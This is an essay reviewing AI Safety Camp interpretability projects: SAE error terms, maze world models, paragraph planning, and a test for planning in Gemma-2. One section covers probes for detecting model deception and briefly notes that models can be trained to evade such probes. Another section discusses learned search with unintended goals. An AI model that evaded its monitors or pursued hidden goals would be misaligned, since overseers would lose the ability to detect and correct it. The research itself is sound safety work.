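Alice Rigg's AISC10 team studied the SAE error term in *What is the functional role of SAE errors* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025), using Gemma-2 2B, a small open language model from Google DeepMind. The team didn't have to train its own SAEs because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for every layer of the model.

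The task was verb agreement across a relative clause: after "The girl that the assistants hate", the model should prefer "goes" to "go". Marks and colleagues had already mapped a circuit for this task, treating each SAE feature as one node and the error at each point in the model as another. To measure a node's importance, a researcher copies its value from a run on "The girls that…" into a run on "The girl that…" and sees how far the model's preference moves towards the plural verb. Doing this for every node takes too much computing, so Kutsyk and colleagues used an approximation:

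$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{other}} - a)$$

Here $a$ is the node's value, $a_{\text{other}}$ is its value in the other run, and $m$ is the difference between the two verbs' scores. The approximation agreed almost perfectly with the real effect for errors in the residual stream, which were the errors they cared about most.

They judged circuits by faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

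$m(M)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ is the score when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when all nodes are fixed at their averages. A circuit gets 1 if it scores as well as the full model and 0 if it scores no better than $m(\varnothing)$.

A few prompts can distort the average faithfulness if the full model barely outscores the empty circuit on them. For example, if the full model scores 0.6 on a prompt and the empty circuit scores 0.5, a circuit that scores 1.5 has a faithfulness of 10. Kutsyk and colleagues therefore kept only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which the model was confident of the right answer. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on roughly half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. They made no claim about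 the original paper's figures, since they had selected nodes differently, but their results are a reason to check how much faithfulness varies between prompts when reading an average score.

In the published circuit, a chain of important errors runs through the middle layers at the last word, "hate", and leads to a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. The team suspected cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each add a part of one feature. A single layer would then contain only an unfinished part of the feature, which may not correspond to any property of the text, and an SAE trained on that layer would leave this part in the error.

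If the errors' only role was to help build the "plural subject" feature, restoring that feature should repair the damage from removing them. The team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages, in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring a single feature was not enough, but restoring the top 25 or so features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. When the team set the errors to zero instead of their averages, restoring 100 features from layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1. This surprised them, because zeroing should disturb the model more.

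In the main experiment, restoring a narrow group of features undid much of the damage, but not all of it. AI Safety Camp's summary says that this can "completely" undo the damage, but that holds only for the zeroing version with the larger set of features.

The team acknowledged that the result also fits other explanations. The errors might contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn and that affect the verb partly through the restored features and partly by another route. Kutsyk and colleagues thought this odd, since about a dozen consecutive SAEs would have to miss something needed for such a common task. The errors might also contain cruder versions of features that the model learned early in training and kept. But removing the errors from layers 11 to 18 alone cut faithfulness to about 0.3, which seems too large an effect for a leftover mechanism.

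A commenter suggested a more mundane explanation, that removing the errors might give later layers activations unlike those in training and cause them to malfunction. Kutsyk replied that copying an error from the other sentence pushes the model towards the other verb, so the errors must carry some information about the particular sentence. The commenter agreed that this made the mundane explanation much weaker, though both effects could be at work.

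A crosscoder should have been a better test, since it is meant to detect one feature across several layers, including those where the feature is still incomplete. The team tried to train one, but many of its features never activated and the reconstruction did not improve as much as they had hoped. They ran out of time before they could try a promising idea, starting with about 1,200 active features per token instead of 120 and gradually lowering the number. Cross-layer superposition remains a reasonable guess about this circuit.

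### Linear probes

A linear probe starts from labelled examples. To find out whether a model represents the truth of a statement, researchers collect its activations on true and false statements and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

is close to 1 for the true ones and close to 0 for the false ones. They then test the probe on statements it has not seen. The result is one direction for one property, whereas an SAE produces thousands of directions and no labels.

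Tim Hua, of Rigg's team, used probes to test another idea about SAE errors. Hua thought a model may compute combinations of simple features that might be too rare for an SAE to learn, and that these would end up in the error. One such combination is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is true. For example, the features could be "Alice is the speaker", where the alternative is Bob, and "the statement is true". A probe given only those two features can't learn their XOR, because no straight line separates the two cases where it holds from the two where it doesn't. If a probe does find the XOR, the model has probably represented it somewhere.

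Probes on the error did find XORs more accurately than probes on the reconstruction, but they also did better on the simple features, which the hypothesis didn't predict. The cause was probably the training method. Hua had used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with its default settings. Its results seemed to depend on the length of the input vectors, and the errors were only about half as long as the activations. When Hua switched to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, accuracy rose everywhere and probes on the full residual stream did best.

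Shivam Raval's team used probes to detect deception and found them competitive with a language-model judge, which reads a model's output and decides whether it is deceptive. Apollo Research reached a similar result in a paper written at about the same time. Raval's team did this work in around six weeks and submitted it to a workshop in mid-February 2025. AI Safety Camp's summary lists later experiments, including steering a model with deception features, comparing types of probe and checking how sensitive the results were to dataset filtering, but gives no figures for them. The result is useful because a probe takes very little compute to run and doesn't depend on deception being evident in the model's output. However, it doesn't show that a probe would detect kinds of deception missing from its training data, and Luke Bailey's experiments showed that developers can train a model to evade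 one.

The case for looking inside models has become stronger since then. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A judge that reads only text sees less of such a model's reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes near-term safety work, including monitors that read activations.

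### Do researchers need autoencoders?

In March 2025, while the camp was still running, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did this better than probes that used SAE features, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites this among several recent failures of SAEs in practical applications, and *SynthSAEBench* notes that SAEs have also done worse than logistic-regression probes elsewhere.

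These results support Ayonrinde's complaint about SAEs but cast some doubt on the remedy. When researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, even a much better SAE may add little to a probe. SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because researchers can't train a probe for something they haven't thought of. In June 2026 Anthropic called SAEs a valuable tool for describing safety-related behaviour. Its researchers find transcripts in which a model does something worrying, then look at which features were active.

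Rigg's team used SAEs for a different reason. They called them "our best unsupervised technique" for finding meaningful directions. The usual argument for SAEs was that superposition makes individual neurons unreadable, so researchers must first untangle them. Several groups challenged that argument in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and traced circuits with the neurons directly. A neuron-based circuit also needs no second model to approximate the layer.

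That October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret, which Cammarata blamed on flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

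Some of the disagreement comes from people defining a neuron's function differently. Earlier work mostly looked at the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" (the program is John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

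In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits the DeepMind result and supports Raval's choice of probes for detecting deception.

Readable neurons also don't guarantee a short explanation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active neurons for each token. In one large model, about 8% of the neurons in the parts tested were enough to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share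 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Explaining one of its predictions would therefore mean reading far more neurons, even if each one were clear.

The neuron results suggest another way to test the guess about verb agreement. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. If this is also true of Gemma-2, researchers could look for neurons in layers 11 to 18 that add to the "plural subject" direction and switch them off, without first training a crosscoder.

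## Looking for search, planning and reasoning inside models

Several camp teams investigated whether a model's activations contain information about what it will do later, such as the route it will take through a maze or the topic of its next paragraph. A monitor that could read this information might catch a harmful answer before the model writes it.

Some accounts of how AI could go wrong, including those behind *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, assume that a system has learned to search through possible actions for ones that achieve a goal. Training might give such a system a goal that its developers did not intend. If researchers could find the goal inside the model, they could check it before anyone relied on the system. Michael Ivanitskiy, who led the maze project, wanted to go further and "re-target" the search, according to the project page *Understanding Search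 in Transformers*.

Finding a plan inside a model would not by itself show that the model searches. Search means comparing possible courses of action, while a plan is a representation of a later action that shapes the earlier ones. A model could have a plan because it has memorised a standard solution. Activations can also contain information about the future without any plan. Halfway through a recipe, they can be used to predict that the next paragraph is about cooking, whether or not the model has planned that paragraph.

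### A map inside a maze solver

The maze project predates AISC9. An earlier round ran at the camp from March to June 2023, according to a former participant's page, *Maze Solving Transformer Models*. The main result is a December 2024 paper, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), which describes two small transformers that solve mazes. All three AISC9 leads are among the eight authors, but the camp is not among the organisations thanked in the acknowledgements. The paper is part of the leads' longer research programme, and it is unclear how much of the paper's work the AISC9 team did.

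The models receive each maze as text that lists the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then gives the start and the target. The model must then write out the route, square by square. Each maze has only one solution. The two models have six layers and about 19 million parameters each, and differ mainly in how they represent a token's position in the text. One, nicknamed Stan, solved 96.6% of mazes, and the other, Terry, 94.3%.

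Spies and colleagues began with attention in the first layer. At each semicolon, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attended to the squares named just before it, apparently collecting each connection in one place. The team then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream after that layer and looked for features that indicate whether a particular connection exists. They found one such feature per connection in Terry and two in Stan, one specific to the connection and one shared by the semicolons in general.

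Two checks supported this account. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction left the models' behaviour unchanged, so the SAE had not missed anything important. When the researchers replaced a head's output with its average over mazes without a given connection, the features the head seemed to build responded as expected.

The main test was to change a feature and watch the model's route. If a model relies on this map, switching on the feature for a connection between two squares separated by a wall should make it walk through the wall. The team tried 200 mazes for each connection, and the models often behaved as if the maze had changed. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked, but the removal result is weak evidence about the features because the mazes used for it had more connections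 than Stan could handle even without interference.

Stan failed when the text listed more connections than its training examples did, but it could sometimes use an extra connection that researchers added directly to its activations. Part of its difficulty with larger mazes therefore came from processing the longer text.

This is good evidence that the models build a map and use it. The group had earlier used linear probes to find a readable map, but could not change the model's behaviour by editing it. Stan's two-part code may explain why, since moving along a single probe direction would also disturb the shared semicolon feature.

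It is not evidence of search, however. The paper does not trace how the later layers turn the map into a route, and the interventions moved walls but not the target. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues on the earlier work, listed giving the model a different goal among its open questions. There is a more direct hint of search in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Some recurrent networks solve more levels when given up to ten extra steps to process the starting position before moving. The speaker in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR AI, took this as a sign that the networks improve their plans step by step.

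### Reading the next paragraph in advance

Nicky Pochinkov's AISC9 team wanted to predict the course of a long text from a model's activations. It published its experiments about a year late, in *Modelling trajectories interim results*.

The first experiment was a warm-up that tested whether the model's activations contained information about text it had already read. The team averaged Mistral 7B's activations over a passage and trained simple classifiers to identify its genre, such as narrative or code. As a control, it did the same with a copy of Mistral whose weights were random. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best classifiers reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1 on passages that Mistral had generated, but 0.71 on a collection of web texts with more categories and more overlap between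 them.

In the paper, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues argued that the classifiers must be using real representations of genre, because they did better on the trained model than in the control. In the post, the team called this gap surprisingly small and suspected that the classifiers relied more on spurious correlations. The post's interpretation seems safer, because even a random network's activations depend on the words in the passage, and brackets and semicolons are enough to identify most code.

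The team then tried to use the activations on the first 100 tokens of a text to predict the activation at token 120, or a combination of the activations for tokens 100 to 120. It used several kinds of predictor, from small networks to fine-tuned language models. The results were "disappointing", and the predictions barely changed from one text to the next. Predicting sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a passage's meaning, worked only slightly better. In hindsight, the team thought it had run too many quick experiments and spent too little time choosing them.

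Pochinkov had more success with other collaborators. The team's post says the work continued with mentees from SPAR, a separate AI safety programme, so the later papers grew out of the camp project but are not clearly its output. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 9B to write one paragraph on each of two unrelated topics. They saved the activations at the blank line between the paragraphs, copied them into a new run whose prompt was only a blank line, and let the model write.

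The copied activations include the last layer, which largely determines the next word. To account for this, Pochinkov and colleagues also ran the model without them but gave it the first one or two tokens of the real paragraph. They compared each generated text with the original using the cosine distance between their sentence embeddings. The average distance was 0.97 with neither tokens nor copied activations, 0.62 with one token, 0.30 with two and 0.21 with the copied activations. The blank line therefore held slightly more information about the paragraph than its first two tokens did. In informal trials with more complex topics, the generated text kept only part of the topic. For example, a paragraph on alternative energy storage became one on alternative energy sources.

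*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) repeated the transfer with Llama 3.2 3B on more varied texts and added a second method. The team trained a linear map from the activations at the blank line to an embedding of the next paragraph, then used an existing decoder to turn the embedding into text. Pochinkov's LessWrong post of the same name presents the work as continuing both the 2024 paper and the trajectories agenda. The table compares the generated text with the paragraph the model actually wrote.

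| What the generator receives | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line only | 0.20 | 4% |
| Copied activations | 0.43 | 43% |
| Embedding from the linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% |

Revealing the first five tokens gave a similarity of 0.50, about as good as either method. The linear map recovered the subject better, but copied activations preserved details more often (15% of cases reached a moderate match, against 3%). Predicting an outline of the whole text worked less well and recovered little beyond the general subject.

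Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning if anyone can decode information about a later passage from its activations before it writes that passage. This standard is easy to meet. Their prompts named the topics to cover, so the activations could reveal the subject just because the model had read the prompt, and neither the blank line nor the five revealed tokens control for that. Comparing the output with a different paragraph from the same text would help. The text alone can also give clues about later passages. In *Using base LCM to monitor LLMs*, a model that works on sentence embeddings predicted the following paragraphs with a similarity of 0.53, although the set-up differed, so the scores are not directly comparable.

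An experiment on timing avoids part of the problem. The researchers again asked Gemma 2 9B for paragraphs on two unrelated topics, and copied activations from different points near the break. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. The prompt named both topics from the start, so something changed when the model reached the break. The researchers concluded that the model is "relatively myopic". But activations copied from the middle of a sentence will mostly make the model finish that sentence, so this test could miss a plan for the next paragraph that was formed earlier.

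### Testing for a plan

Alice Rigg's AISC10 team used a stricter definition, under which a plan has to affect what the model writes on the way to its goal. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) is a camp paper, because AI Safety Camp lists it among the edition's results and all five authors were on the team.

The starting point was a finding that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different second line, ending in "habit".

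Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. It applies when a model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. An SAE feature with decoder direction $d_f$ that is active at an earlier position $t$ must meet two conditions to count as part of a plan for $y_m$.

1. It encodes the future token. Multiplying $d_f$ by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores puts $y_m$ among the highest-scoring tokens.
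2. It influences the path. The researchers replace the residual-stream vector $x_t$ with $x_t - \alpha d_f$, for some positive $\alpha$, and let the model write the rest again. The next token $y_n$ must change, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear.

In one of the team's examples, the model writes a program that sorts pairs by their second value. It writes a call to Python's `sorted` function with the name of the list, then a comma, then a rule that sorts by item 1 (Python counts from 0). Just before the model writes the comma, features at the word `sorted` already promote "1". When those features are suppressed, the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, "1" never appears, and the program fails its tests. By the team's definition, the model wrote the comma because it was going to write "1".

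In improvisation, a feature also promotes the later token, but suppressing the feature makes a difference only immediately before the model writes that token. The researchers made no judgment if suppression made the model write nonsense. They also made none if the later token was already in the prompt, because the model might just be attending to it.

Testing every feature at every layer and position would take about 40 million runs for a prompt of 100 tokens, so the team first found a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that accounted for most of the model's next-token prediction. It then suppressed related features together in clusters of about 50.

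On the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B ended its line with "a crunchy habit", and no features met both conditions. Some features in the circuit for "habit" responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so Gemma seems to have improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude planned ahead.

For code, the researchers took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma solves. They could label only 24, of which 13 involved planning and 11 improvisation. The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning problems. In one of its failures, it had two competing plans, and suppressing the wrong one produced the right answer. The team concluded that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. That example supports the conclusion,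 but the gap in scores could also mean that the planning problems were harder.

Another of the team's examples raises doubts about the test. For a program that computes the $n$-th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, the earliest feature said to plan the "2" is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. In the standard wording of these prompts, "find" comes before the name of the number. Attention only carries information forward, so activations at "find" can't depend on which number the task asks for or its formula. This feature therefore met both of the test's conditions without being a plan, though features at later positions may still hold a real one.

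The test can also miss plans. It detects only what the SAEs capture, and Rigg's other subteam had found that SAE errors in this same model matter a great deal for verb agreement. Gemma may therefore have planned its rhyme in a way that the SAEs failed to represent. The simpler explanation is that a model with two billion parameters plans less than Claude does. The team expected models of different size and training to differ in this way. The comparison of rhymes uses only one couplet, though, so it can't show which explanation is right.

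### Punctuation, reasoning and equations

Sonakshi Chauhan's AISC10 team asked whether language models reason or only match patterns. The team intervened on the activations at punctuation marks while models worked through conditional statements ("if…then") and quantified ones ("all…"). According to the team's summary, which gives no effect sizes, GPT-2 relied heavily on punctuation in several layers, DeepSeek in a single layer and Gemma not at all. The team also swapped layers to see whether models keep the parts of a statement separate or combine them early into a fixed summary, and the models differed here too.

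The punctuation result resembles those for the semicolons in the maze models and the blank lines in Pochinkov's work. A separator carries little meaning of its own, so a model can use that position to store a summary of what came before. Gemma appears to be an exception, although Pochinkov's team found a good deal of information at its blank lines. The two results are compatible because the tasks were very different, and a model can store information at a position even if a particular answer doesn't depend on it. These results show where some of the information is, but they don't settle whether the models reason, since a model that only matched patterns would also have to store information somewhere.

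Valentin Slepukhin's team chose a subject in which the right method is known. It studied transformers that read a series of numbers and either predict the next one or infer the differential equation behind the series, which describes how a quantity changes. A program can estimate the rate of change by subtracting neighbouring values:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \approx \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

The team reported a pattern inside the transformer that resembled this calculation, but called the result preliminary and planned to validate it. One check would be to disrupt the pattern and see whether the transformer's predictions fail as they would with a wrong derivative.

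### From toy models to large ones

The leads had reasons besides limited computing power for starting with small models and simple tasks. In the AISC9 maze proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, they wrote that structures are easier to find in small models and that a maze solver is easier to evaluate than a chess player. A maze can also have an explicit or an implied goal, which is useful when looking for goals inside a model. The leads acknowledged that applying methods from toy models to large language models is "challenging". Slepukhin hoped that lessons from equations would carry over to language if different learning systems tend to arrive at the same abstractions, but whether they do is an open question.

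Víctor Levoso Fernández was more doubtful in *Out-of-context learning interpretability*, expecting to understand at least a small part of some toy models "in a way that might or might not relate to realistic models". If the work went well, the team would look for the same structures in Pythia or GPT-2. Out-of-context learning matters for safety because a model that combines separate facts from its training might infer things about its own situation that it was never given.

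Paul Colognese and Arun Jose planned to build toy agents and use probes to look for their objectives, as a step towards detecting objectives in real systems. A search found no published results from their team. Jamie Coombes's plan for a shared software library, *High-Level Mechanistic Interpretability Activation Engineering Library*, probably led to *obvs*, a usable open-source library for which Coombes is the contact. It has scripts for reproducing standard results and includes Patchscopes, a technique that moves activations into a new context and inspired Pochinkov's transfers. Other developers have since released open tools for tracing circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

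The methods have transferred between models better than the findings. Changing an SAE feature and watching the output worked in a 19-million-parameter maze solver, and Rigg's team did the same in a model a hundred times larger, using the ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs. But the mechanisms varied even between similar models. Stan and Terry learned the same task and stored the same map in different ways. Mechanisms also differed between GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma for punctuation, and between Gemma and Claude for the same couplet.

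Failing to find planning in a small model is especially weak evidence about large ones. Nainani and colleagues cite earlier work by Wilson Wu and others that found little sign of small models representing future tokens, and somewhat more in larger models. Anthropic's recent models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives them more capacity for plans that never appear in the text. Nainani and colleagues intended to run their test on larger Gemma models. Testing many couplets at each model size would show whether planned rhymes become more common as models grow.
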